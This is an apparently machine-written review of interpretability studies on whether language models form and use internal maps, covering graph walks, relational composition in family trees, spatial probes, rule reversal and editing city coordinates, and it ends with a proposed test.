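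Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama both copies and infers structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks around a ring of the same words, and found the two layouts in perpendicular directions of the hidden states. They also inserted the model's last hidden state from a grid walk into a run on a ring walk. In late layers, this made the model favour the grid's neighbours, even for links that had never occurred in the ring walk. However, this does not rule out copying, because a late hidden state already contains most of the model's next prediction and the grid walk could have supplied those links. A better test was to add one general "grid minus ring" direction. This recovered 45% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but was much less effective for links that had not occurred.

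Graph tracing is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses a map. Researchers still use it, for instance in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which scores models on the probability they give to valid neighbours. A better test needs a question that cannot be answered directly from the walk.

### Two steps down

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called adaptive world modelling. The model first reads a walk, then pairs of words that follow a hidden rule, such as "the second word is two steps below the first", and has to complete another pair. The example pairs are necessary because the walk would fit a rotated grid equally well, so it does not show which way is down. Words two steps apart are never next to each other in the walk, so copying a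 word that came right after the first one in the walk gives the wrong answer.

The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. They chose the walk length at which each model's hidden states best matched the layout. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models still answered correctly only about 40% of the time for both the one-step and the two-step rule. Picking a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time for the one-step rule.

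The two-step score may depend even less on knowledge of the grid. A 4-by-4 grid contains eight pairs of words two steps apart in a given direction, and no word belongs to more than one pair. The prompt gave six pairs and the first word of a seventh. A model that ruled out those 13 words and guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time without knowing anything about the layout.

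Lepori and colleagues then checked whether the rule itself was too hard by replacing the walk with a list of every word's coordinates. Some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so they could often learn the rule from a map in plain text. This doesn't quite show that the models had failed to use a good internal map, because written coordinates are exact, while the grid in the hidden states may be blurred.

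Longer walks did not help, and neither did starting the prompt with three completed versions of the task on the same grid, which should have made it clear that the pairs were related to the walk. The team also found that the words' hidden states were less grid-like in the pairs than in the walk, and took this as a sign that the models were not carrying the map over to the new task. Arditi's explanation also predicts less grid-like states in the pairs, because a word there no longer follows one of its neighbours.

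Even in ordinary graph tracing, a short delay hurt performance. The models reliably predicted valid next words when the walk was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it, but they struggled when the walk came in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The hidden states matched the layout about equally well in both cases.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" for a given prompt if it plays a causal role in the response, and "inert" otherwise. The same representation can be deployable for one task and inert for another. The grid in Llama may help it choose the next word, as Ransome's experiment suggests, while a similar grid does nothing for a two-step rule. However, Lepori and colleagues inferred that the map was inert from the models' failures, and did not erase it to see whether the answers stayed the same.

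### Reasoning models on the same task

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Given walks of 1,500 words or lists of 1,500 linked pairs, some did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Lines are easier partly because a word on a line has at most two others exactly two steps away, while a word in the middle of a 4-by-4 grid has six.

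Both Gemini models got nearly every answer right when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they had no trouble with the rule. They could also usually tell that a walk came from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid. That question was much easier, because a description counted as correct if it mentioned the right kind of grid, even if it put every word in the wrong place. The reasoning models improved when they were told the size of the grid and that the pairs linked positions on it, but they still made mistakes. They probably struggled mainly to reconstruct the full layout from the walk.

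Gemini 2.5 Pro usually got worse when Lepori and colleagues limited its reasoning to 128 tokens, but the smaller Flash model often improved when they switched its reasoning off. They speculate that Flash then relied on its hidden states instead of faulty written reasoning.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) that models can do much better on the two-step rule if the prompt first shows them how to do the task. Each demonstration uses a new arrangement of words and contains a walk, some example pairs and the answer to a final pair. The model cannot reuse an answer from an earlier grid, so the main thing it can carry over is how to do the task.

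The researchers gave models up to 32 demonstrations on five kinds of grid, with walks only 48 to 80 words long. They left out questions whose answer came exactly two words before or after the given word in the walk. They also left out lines, where copying the word from two positions earlier could give the right answer.

Demonstrations helped all nine models, which came from seven families, and accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations before levelling off. The models included Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, which are newer than any in Lepori and colleagues' study. Some of the improvement may come from elimination, because demonstrations on a 4-by-4 grid could also teach a model that the answer is never a word already used in the pairs.

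The earlier prompt may have failed because it contained only three completed tasks. All three also used the same grid, so they did less to distinguish the method from the particular words. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which change led to the different results.

### The map is no clearer, but it has moved

Demonstrations might have helped by giving the models a better map. To test this, Matsutani and colleagues trained linear probes to project the hidden states of words in the final walk onto a plane where linked words should be close together. They scored each probe by how often it placed a randomly chosen linked pair closer together than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results on the 4-by-4 grid for Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three Qwen3 models they tested.

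| Layer | Probe score, no demonstrations | Probe score, 16 demonstrations | First probe reused with 16 demonstrations | Overlap between the two planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

The map was no easier to decode after 16 demonstrations than before, but the later layers seemed to encode it in a different plane. Overlap between the planes found by two probes ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Going from 16 to 32 demonstrations changed the planes much less, with overlaps between 0.83 and 0.97, so the low overlaps between the planes found before and after the first 16 are probably not just fitting noise.

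Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the new location makes the map easier for the rest of the network to read. They also found that, with demonstrations, the model drew more on the walk and less on the example pairs when it was about to answer. It may therefore have partly learned which part of the prompt to use.

### Erasing the map

To test whether the models used the map, the team removed, at every layer, the part of each word's hidden state that lay in the probe's plane. They then fitted a new probe to what remained and repeated the process, 20 times in all. For comparison, they removed equally large parts of the hidden states in random directions.

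In Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid, erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 11% without demonstrations and 10% with 16. Random erasure reduced it by about 20% without demonstrations but only 5% with 16. Erasing the map became the more harmful of the two because the demonstrations made the model much less sensitive to random erasure, while its sensitivity to losing the map hardly changed.

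The pattern was similar across the 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five grids. Erasing the map did more harm than random erasure in only one combination without demonstrations, but in nine with 16 demonstrations. Adding the demonstrations made erasing the map more harmful relative to random erasure in all 15 combinations, and this change was statistically significant in 12. In absolute terms, however, the harm from erasing the map increased in only eight.

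This is reasonable evidence that the map contributes more to the answer, relative to other information, once the model has seen demonstrations. The contribution looks small, but the experiment may understate it because the erasure was incomplete. A new probe in layer 20 still scored 0.68 after all 20 rounds. Matsutani and colleagues say that greater use of the map is only one reason for the improvement.

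Together with Lepori and colleagues' results, these experiments suggest that a model can build a map without being able to use it for a particular task, and that this inability need not be permanent. Adding demonstrations left the model's weights unchanged and the quality of its map roughly the same. A model that fails after a single walk may therefore be more capable than its performance suggests.

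Models sometimes use structure learned from a prompt even without this kind of help. *Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026) reports that models asked to infer a concept from its description build a shared subspace in their middle and late layers, and that intervening on this subspace affects their answers. Identifying a concept is closer to what language models do in ordinary text than following a rule on a grid of unrelated words is.

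### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues also tried demonstrations on more practical tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In Mind2Web, it chooses the next action on a web page. They also gave models lists of Othello moves without naming the game and asked for the next move. The demonstrations used different rules, websites and board positions from the test questions.

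Performance improved on all four benchmarks, but the researchers did not test whether the models used any map. Demonstrations also teach the format of an answer and what sort of answer to expect. In Othello, for example, a model could improve by noticing that the answer is always an unused square. The models solved so few ARC puzzles outright that the team counted correct cells instead, and a model can get many cells right without finding the rule.

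## Intervention experiments: changing the internal states behind relational inference

Researchers have replaced parts of models' hidden states and predicted which wrong answers the models should then give. Most of these experiments used small sets of relations, such as family trees. The results suggest that language models usually store individual relations and join them when a question requires it.

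### From Dallas to Sacramento

One of the simplest examples involves facts learned in training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

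To look for the intermediate step, the team trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features, found by using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

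A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model must be able to look up the capital of whichever American state its hidden states represent. The swap does not rule out other routes to "Austin", and the team concluded that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps. Some other swaps worked only with a stronger edit, mostly when the replacement was not an American state. Those results are weaker evidence because strong edits can push hidden states to values that ordinary text never produces.

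Lindsey and colleagues also chose examples that worked. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model needed only two links to answer this question, one from the city to its state and one from the state to its capital, so it did not need to know where Dallas is on a map.

### Two relations among three people

Qin and colleagues studied relations that a model learns from its prompt. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model then had to give a one-word answer to a question, such as whether Carol's grandmother is Alice.

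The team used 14 kinds of relation from four families: family trees, orderings (such as age, height or position from east to west), signed interactions (such as one gene activating or repressing another) and equivalences (such as whether two variables are equal). The families differ in how relations combine. If person A is older than B, and B is older than C, then A is older than C. But if gene A represses gene B, and B represses gene C, then A in effect activates C.

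The experiments used 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered without extra training, worked examples or written reasoning. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relations, and they did about as well when the names were random three-letter strings.

The researchers then recorded the hidden states at every layer for each token in the two statements. They combined recordings from different prompts into what they call a mosaic. To find out what a mosaic contained, they ran the model on a prompt with placeholder statements, replaced those statements' hidden states with the mosaic, and asked a question. The model could learn about the family only from the mosaic.

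This method differs from a linear probe in that the model itself has to extract the information and use it to answer. It therefore works only when the model can do the task, which makes some results for weaker models hard to interpret. The team ran each experiment 50 times with new names. The detailed results below are for Gemma-3-27B and family trees unless stated otherwise.

### Putting Eve in Beth's place

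In the first experiment, one prompt described Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol. Another described Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the first mention of "Beth" with those at the first mention of "Eve".

If the hidden states at "Eve" contain the fact that her mother is Daisy, that fact should move with them, and the model should still name Daisy as Eve's mother. Language models do seem to store some facts from training as attributes attached to a name. If the hidden states instead contain Eve's name and a label for her place in the family, with the relations stored separately, Eve should take over Beth's place and the model should name Alice as her mother.

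The model answered Alice, and the edit barely raised the probability of Daisy. The model also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol and that Alice's granddaughter was still Carol. When asked for Alice's daughter, it split the probability between Beth and Eve. This makes sense if both names now referred to the same position in the family, because the second "Beth" was still in the prompt.

A model could get some of these answers just by remembering the order of the words. After the edit, the words would read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which would explain the answer that Alice is Eve's mother but not the answer that Carol is Eve's daughter. Two other tests exchanged the word-position information attached to Alice and Beth. One swapped the hidden states of the two names. The other took each name's hidden states from a prompt padded with spaces, so that the name appeared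 where the other normally would. The answers barely changed in either case.

The model had therefore inferred, while processing the text, that the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second were the same person. This pattern held for all 14 kinds of relation and every model that could do the task.

### Exchanging two people

If a hidden state contains both a name and a place in the family, the simplest way to combine them is addition. For a person with name *n* and role *s*, the hidden state would be

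*a*(*n*, *s*) ≈ name part(*n*) + role part(*s*).

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and is the sum of what a person's name and role contribute. Alice's name contributes (5, 1) and Carol's (2, 3), while the role of grandmother contributes (0, 4) and the role of granddaughter (3, 0). The state for Alice as the grandmother is then (5, 5), and the state for Carol as the granddaughter is (5, 3). Changing the role from grandmother to granddaughter adds (3, −4), whoever the person is. Adding this to Alice's state gives (8, 1), the state for Alice as the granddaughter. Subtracting it from Carol's state gives (2, 7), the state for Carol as the grandmother.

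These four points form a parallelogram like the one Courellis's team found in hippocampal neurons, but with names instead of pictures and roles instead of contexts. In a language model, researchers can also use the parallelogram to change the answer.

Qin and colleagues estimated the change of role from two other prompts, one in which Daisy was the grandmother and one in which she was the granddaughter. They subtracted her hidden states in the first prompt from those in the second, which cancelled her name and left what they call a role-swap vector. When they added this vector to Alice's hidden states and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if the two had exchanged roles. Since the vector came from a family with different names, it could not have contained the answer.

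The swap worked for most relations and models, and the notable failures all involved orderings. Qin and colleagues suspect that tokens after a name also carry information about that person's role. The swap leaves those tokens unchanged, so the model may receive conflicting information.

It is less clear that the vector stands for a role in the family. In these prompts the grandmother was always the first person mentioned and the granddaughter the last, so the vector could equally encode a change from first person mentioned to last. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B do encode order of mention. Their prompts gave several facts about each of several people or objects, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. In the middle layers, the hidden state at an answer such as "Berlin"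 encoded two numbers. One gave Jose's place in the order of people mentioned, and the other gave the place of that type of fact in the order of fact types.

These hidden states formed a grid on a plane, with one cell for each combination of person and fact. The researchers moved the hidden state at "Berlin" gradually across the plane and measured how strongly the model favoured "Berlin" as an answer. The model favoured it most when the hidden state was in the cell for the fact they had asked about, and less the further the state moved from that cell. Similar changes in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy. The grid works more like a table, with a row for each person and a column for each kind of fact, and is not a map of any space.

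Labels based on order of mention would still be compatible with a relational graph, because the family structure would be in the links between nodes, and the nodes do not have to mean anything by themselves. Researchers could test what the role-swap vector encodes by deriving the vector from prompts that mention the grandmother last and checking whether it still exchanges Alice and Carol.

### Joining the links when the question comes

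A model could represent the family in two ways. It could store the link from Alice to Beth and the link from Beth to Carol, and join them only when asked about Alice and Carol. Qin and colleagues call this retrospective composition. Or it could combine the relations as it reads, which is prospective composition. If Beth is one generation below Alice and Carol is one below Beth, the model would place Carol two generations below Alice. This resembles path integration, with relations in place of steps. Every person would already have a location in a shared coordinate system when the question came.

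To test this, the researchers used two prompts with the same names:

| | First statement | Second statement | Carol's relation to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control prompt | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | Granddaughter |
| Donor prompt | Alice has mother Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | Sister |

The words "has daughter Carol" are the same in both prompts, but they follow a different first statement in each. The researchers replaced the control prompt's hidden states for these words with those from the donor prompt. If these states contain only the link between Beth and Carol, the model should still treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If they contain Carol's place in the whole family, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister.

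Carol generally remained the granddaughter. Results were similar for the other relations and models, so the main finding is that the models rely mostly on a relational graph and compose its links retrospectively.

The experiment has a gap because the researchers left the full stop after "Carol" as it was in the control prompt. Transformers can gather information about a sentence at its punctuation, and if the model had stored the combined relation there, it would still have identified Carol as the granddaughter. Qin and colleagues also attribute the failed swaps in orderings to extra information carried by later tokens. Moving the full stop as well would close the gap.

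There were also clear exceptions, mostly in family trees. When the researchers reversed the two prompts, Beth was Alice's mother, and the hidden states for "has daughter Carol" came from the prompt in which Carol was Alice's granddaughter. Of the four questions they report about this mosaic, Gemma-3-27B's answers followed the donor prompt on two, as prospective composition predicts, and the control prompt on another.

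The fourth question was about Beth and Carol. The edit disrupted the model's answer even though both prompts state that Carol is Beth's daughter. This is difficult to explain if the model stores only links. It makes more sense if the model also stores locations, because after the edit Beth is one generation above Alice and Carol is two below. That puts them three generations apart, so they cannot be mother and daughter.

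Llama-3.1-70B also deviated, without the prompts being reversed. In plots of its hidden states, those at the second "daughter" depended on both relations, while those at "Carol" depended mainly on the latest one. Both kinds of information may therefore be present, and nobody yet knows why a model uses one or the other for a particular question. Some orderings also shifted towards the donor prompt, but these cases are hard to interpret. If Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, the right answer about Alice and Carol is "unknown", which the models do not reliably give.

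Retrospective composition makes it easy to correct a single link, but longer paths require a longer search. This may be why GPT-5.4 got worse on longer paths when Xu and colleagues switched off its written reasoning. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models and models that write out their reasoning may do better partly because they have more room for such a search. Written steps also produce new hidden states, so a model may revise its map as it reasons.

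These prompts contained only two links, which are easy to join. Coordinates would be more useful to a model that had to answer many questions about a town of 20 places. Baumgartner and colleagues' small model formed coordinates after a long walk on a grid and specialized training. The results here show that models can make simple inferences without a metric map, but they do not rule out such maps in large models, because most of the relations in this experiment do not specify a distance and none requires two dimensions.

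### A false memory that works in one direction

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model with this kind of graph would have to find Beth's place from her name, move to her mother's place, and find the name that goes with it. Qin and colleagues looked for the first and last steps in the model's attention keys and values. In the first step, the key should contain a name and the value a place in the family, and in the last step the reverse.

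The researchers removed names from selected keys and values by replacing each with its average over 100 prompts that had the same relations but different names. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later layers, but not with the opposite arrangement. We would expect this if a model finds the place first and the name afterwards. The split between earlier and later layers worked at the halfway point for Gemma and Llama, but had to be two-thirds of the way through for the Qwen models.

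The team then removed names from more and more of the remaining keys and values, starting with those that seemed to matter least. Performance did not begin to decline significantly until only about 200 (roughly 1% of the total) still contained names.

These included the values that led from Alice's place in the family to her name. The researchers replaced them with the corresponding values for Daisy. When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model still answered Beth, but when asked who Beth's mother was, it now answered Daisy. These answers contradict each other, and the error appeared only when the question asked for a daughter's mother.

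Direction matters less for yes-or-no questions, because a model can answer them by comparing two places without retrieving a name. When the researchers edited the keys that led from Alice's name to her place, the model agreed both that Beth's mother was Daisy and that Daisy's daughter was Beth.

The false memory is good evidence that the edited values can determine the answer, because it produced the mistake the researchers had predicted. It does not show that the model needs those values. At some points in the removal process, the model could answer using either the selected keys and values alone or the rest alone, so a researcher who had only deleted the selected set might have concluded that it did nothing. Qin and colleagues think this redundancy could also explain why some edits had unexpected results in other tasks.

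They compare the whole procedure to a classical computer program that manipulates symbols, but stress that the comparison is approximate. Their experiments show more about how the model connects names to places than about how it gets from one place to the next. Following the link from Beth to her mother is the step that most resembles using a map, and tracing it would require a different kind of experiment.

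### Following moves in space

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, keep track of positions and directions. The models had to solve three kinds of problem in English, Chinese and Arabic. In the first, they had to combine statements such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C". In the second, they had to work out which way someone was facing after several turns. In the third, they had to follow instructions to move, rotate or reflect a point and find its final position. They picked each answer from a list without writing out any steps.

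For the third problem, the researchers replaced a model's hidden states with states for a different position. In layers 14 to 18, this shifted the answers towards the path that would follow from that position, but in the final layers it had little effect. Linear probes also detected the position most clearly in the middle and later-middle layers, with a sharp decline towards the end.

An and colleagues conclude that these representations are short-lived and poorly connected to the model's decisions. But a representation can fade because the model has already used it. To choose an answer from a list, the model has to convert a position into one of the options before its last layer. Baumgartner and colleagues' exploring model also replaced its coordinates with a list of available moves in the last two layers, which it predicted well.

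A bigger problem is that even the best representations were poor. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, tested in English, the best probes reached an R² of 0.40 for the final position and 0.37 for the relation between two objects, far below the fit for coordinates in Baumgartner's model. For the direction someone was facing, R² was around zero, which fits the difficulty many larger models had with changes of viewpoint in described rooms.

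The representations also seemed specific to each problem. Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features extracted from the hidden states overlapped between problems, whereas a single map should serve all three. However, the best layer was chosen separately for each problem, so part of the difference could come from comparing different layers.

Removing the most important spatial features reduced Qwen's accuracy by 14.5% on problems that required following moves and by 29% on problems that required following turns. Removing other features made almost no difference. The 29% figure means little because Qwen never solved more than 28% of the problems with turns, which is close to guessing. A drop of 29 percentage points is therefore impossible, and a relative drop of 29% would only take Qwen from about chance to slightly below it. Llama scored 4% or less on every problem, far worse than guessing, although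 probes could read positions from it about as well as from Qwen. The most likely explanation is that Llama did not answer in the required format.

Deleting features can harm a model for reasons unrelated to the information they carry, so it helps to test whether putting the information back restores the answer. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* reports both tests on the shared subspace that models build for such inferences. Deleting the subspace made performance significantly worse, and putting it back after corrupting the model's processing restored performance. An and colleagues' best evidence comes from replacing one position with another, which they tested on one kind of problem in a small model.

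### A rule that reverses without warning

Researchers can also intervene by training a model to represent a problem differently. Zeng and Wang did this with the task Courellis's patients performed, in which all the correct answers reverse without warning. They replaced the pictures with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq", and the model had to answer "left" or "right" to each. The model read the earlier trials and their correct responses as lines of text.

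As in the study of patients, the key trial came right after the first mistake following a reversal, when a different word appeared for the first time under the new rule. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials was significantly above chance. This standard is demanding for a short session, because with only nine reversals a model has to get at least eight of the nine key trials right.

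Only 16.2% of the sessions with open-weight models met the criterion. The commercial models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally met it more often. People met it significantly more often than language models did. Across the 11 open-weight models, the rate rose with size and had a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

The comparison with people is less reliable than the trend with size because it relies on only 41 human sessions and 27 from commercial models, compared with 328 from open-weight models. Zeng and Wang also excluded 17 of the original 58 people because their overall accuracy was below 80%. Somebody who relearns every word separately makes four mistakes after each reversal. Reversals came about every 24 trials on average, so such a person would score only about 83% even with no other mistakes, and a few careless errors would get them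 excluded. The cut-off therefore probably removed many of the people who were not inferring the rule, which made people look better at inference than they were.

In sessions with inference, the models' hidden states came closer to forming a parallelogram. After a word appeared, a probe trained to identify the current rule in some conditions scored 67% on others, compared with 58% in sessions without inference. This gap was largest in the higher layers. The parallelism score was also higher in sessions with inference, at 0.55 compared with 0.47.

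Just before the word appeared, however, the same kind of probe scored 91% in sessions with inference and 88% in sessions without it. The models therefore had a good general representation of the rule even when they failed to apply it to a new word. The patients' hippocampus lacked this representation in sessions without inference. This difference may exist because a language model can still attend to every earlier trial in its prompt, whereas a person has to remember them.

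Sorting the sessions by success also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Models and people both recovered quickly after one mistake in the sessions with inference, but Zeng and Wang had selected those sessions for that quick recovery. Larger models also contributed more of these sessions, and their representations of the rule were more parallel before a word appeared, so some of the difference in geometry could come from model size. The statistical test does not rule this out, because it shuffled sessions from all the models together. A more persuasive result is that, within the sessions that showed inference, the geometry was weaker on trials that the models got wrong.

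Zeng and Wang then trained the open-weight models to have the geometry. They adjusted the hidden states so that a change of rule moved them in the same direction whatever the response and reward were, and did the same for changes of response and reward. They did not train the models to predict the right response. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and average accuracy on the key trials rose from 45% to 63%. Training only the higher layers raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, while training only the lower ones raised it by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

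This is the best evidence so far that the geometry helps models infer the rule, but the training may have helped mainly by teaching the models to keep track of the rule, with the parallel arrangement as a side effect. To calculate the changes, the researchers had to label each trial with the rule in force, which a model normally has to work out for itself. Training a model to separate the two rules without making the changes parallel would help distinguish these explanations.

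Ordinary training to predict the responses and rewards in the task worked better still, raising the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%. The models' representations of the rule also became more parallel, although the training didn't require this. Both methods changed the models' weights, so they show what a model can learn to do rather than how a model without this training solves the task. To study that, researchers could use the method that exchanged Alice and Carol, adding the vector for a change of rule mid-session and checking whether the model reverses its answers to all four words.

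## Testing whether stored geography is used to compute distances and routes

A probe can read a rough latitude and longitude for Cape Town from a language model's hidden states, and the same model may give a sensible distance from Cape Town to Bogotá. But the model could have memorised that distance or worked it out from other distances. To test whether it uses the coordinates, researchers have to change them in the hidden states and check whether the model's answer changes by the amount that geometry predicts. Few published experiments come close to this with real places.

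### Moving a city inside a model

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the hidden states of city names in GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They changed each state until a probe placed the city closer to or further from its true location, then asked the model which country the city was in. Moving cities away from their true locations cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to almost zero. Moving them closer raised it by only 0.2 points.

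The drop alone is weak evidence, because a large enough edit can ruin an answer without changing the city's location. A more specific test used a separate classifier trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When the edit moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not enough to change its top answer. This suggests the edit carried some geographic meaning. But a model can name a city's country without using coordinates, and the experiment didn't test distances.

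Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, changed the longitude that Llama 2 13B stated for a place. They pushed the place's hidden states along a chosen direction in small steps and recorded the model's answer at each step. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated longitude was 0.55, compared with 0.84 for people's birth years. The correlation for longitude may be lower partly because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific.

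The same edits also changed answers about properties they were not meant to affect, with an average correlation of 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some directions encode large and small numbers in general. If so, an edit to longitude could make a model state a larger distance without changing where the model places the city. They left open whether models use these directions to compare two things.

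El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 3 8B in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*. They asked the model, for example, whether Cairo's latitude is higher than Jerusalem's, and shifted the hidden state of the second place along the direction that best predicted latitude. This changed the answer only slightly more often than a random shift did. The difference was much clearer for birth and death years.

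The latitude test had little chance of succeeding, because the unedited model got only 56% of these yes-or-no questions right with its best prompt. The test included only places whose latitude the model could give correctly to the nearest whole degree, so the model often gave both latitudes correctly but failed to identify which was higher. The measure also counted every changed answer, whether or not the change was in the predicted direction.

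Two other experiments used invented spaces, so they don't test whether models use stored geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes edits that changed a model's answers about where one object was relative to another in scenes described in the prompt. The edits worked in 446 of 600 cases, including every case of "left", "above" and "below" but only 5% of cases of "behind". However, the researchers edited the last token before the answer, so they may have made the word "left" more likely without changing where the model represented the object. In the other experiment, An and colleagues edited a point's position in problems with instructions to move it.

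In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) used 249 real British places but did not edit their locations. They gave Gemma 2 2B text saying that a place was, for example, "two hundred miles from the city of", and replaced some of the model's internal states with those from a sentence that said "near the city of". This had the strongest effect in the early layers, at the end of the number. The preliminary result shows that a stated distance affects which city the model names next, but not how the model would work out a distance from two place names.

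### A city known only by its distances

Another approach is to teach a model some distances and see what it infers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337", then trained GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions from each to known cities. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each label, all involving known cities at least 2,000 km away. The team added noise to the distances so that they would not exactly match published figures.

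When asked directly which city a code name stood for, the trained model gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. It also assigned a 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. It did this without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed.

The model may have worked out City 50337's position from several distances or, more simply, matched those distances to a memorised list of rough distances from Paris to many cities. Noise prevents exact matches but not approximate ones. A place in the middle of an ocean would be a harder test, because there is no existing list of distances from it to match. Park's imaginary Atlantic cities were such places, and his model could not use them in other tasks after learning their distances, though it could after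 learning angles.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the code-name experiment on Gemma 3 12B. For Tokyo, adding a single learned vector to the code name's hidden states worked to some extent in layers 14 to 16. They suggest that training steers the code name towards the model's existing representation of the city, which would mean that the model learns a new name for Tokyo rather than adding a new place to a map.

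In a similar task with unnamed mathematical functions, the learned vectors had little in common with the obvious choice, the difference between the hidden states of the real name and the code name. Different training runs also produced rather different vectors. An edit can therefore have the right effect without following the direction the model normally uses.

### When an edited fact does not spread

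Researchers who study knowledge editing test what else changes when they alter one fact in a model. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the model's answers should also place the museum in Italy and far from Notre-Dame. Cohen and colleagues called such consequences "ripple effects" in 2023, when editing methods often changed the chosen fact but not its consequences. Treutlein and colleagues contrast their result with this literature, since their models did apply what they learned to new questions.

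If an edit meant to change a place's location doesn't change the model's distance answers, that is only weak evidence against a map. The edit may have changed how the model completes one kind of sentence without changing the stored location, so the distance could stay the same even if the model computes it from a map.

It is also hard to change one property of a city in a model without changing others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tried to do this in Llama-2-7B. For example, they took the part of Tokyo's hidden state that seemed to encode its continent and put it into Paris's. The model's output should then place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. They scored each method by averaging how often it changed the intended property and how often it preserved the rest. The best method scored 60% on cities and other items it had not been fitted to, compared with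 about 40% for replacing the whole hidden state. Even that method could not separate latitude from longitude, or country from language.

### A proposed test

Researchers could combine these methods to test directly whether a model calculates with coordinates. The test described next is a proposal and has no results.

The model should have open weights and public training text, as OLMo 2 does, so that researchers can search the text for pairs of cities whose distance it never states. The unedited model also has to answer distance questions well, or researchers will have no ability to explain. They would then fit probes for location to the part of each city's hidden state that can't be predicted from the city's country and static word vectors. Barenholtz found that some information about location remains after removing what both predict.

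To shift a city by a known amount, suppose a probe with weights *w* reads longitude from a hidden state *h*. The smallest edit that changes the reading by δ degrees is

*h*_new = *h* + δ *w* / ‖*w*‖².

If *w* is (3, 4), then ‖*w*‖² is 25, and moving a city 20 degrees west means adding −20 × (3, 4)/25 = (−2.4, −3.2). The longitude reading then changes by 3 × (−2.4) + 4 × (−3.2) = −20. The edit should also leave the latitude reading unchanged. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) used the same general idea to move a graded property of verbs towards chosen values, and the model's choice of sentence structure shifted too.

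A probe's scale for longitude may differ from the model's, so researchers should first ask the edited model for the city's longitude and adjust the size of the edit until the answer matches the intended value. They should then ask for distances, bearings, the nearer of two cities and routes, each with and without written reasoning. When the output includes reasoning, they must repeat the edit at every new mention of the city, because each mention has its own, unedited hidden state.

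### Cape Town in the Atlantic

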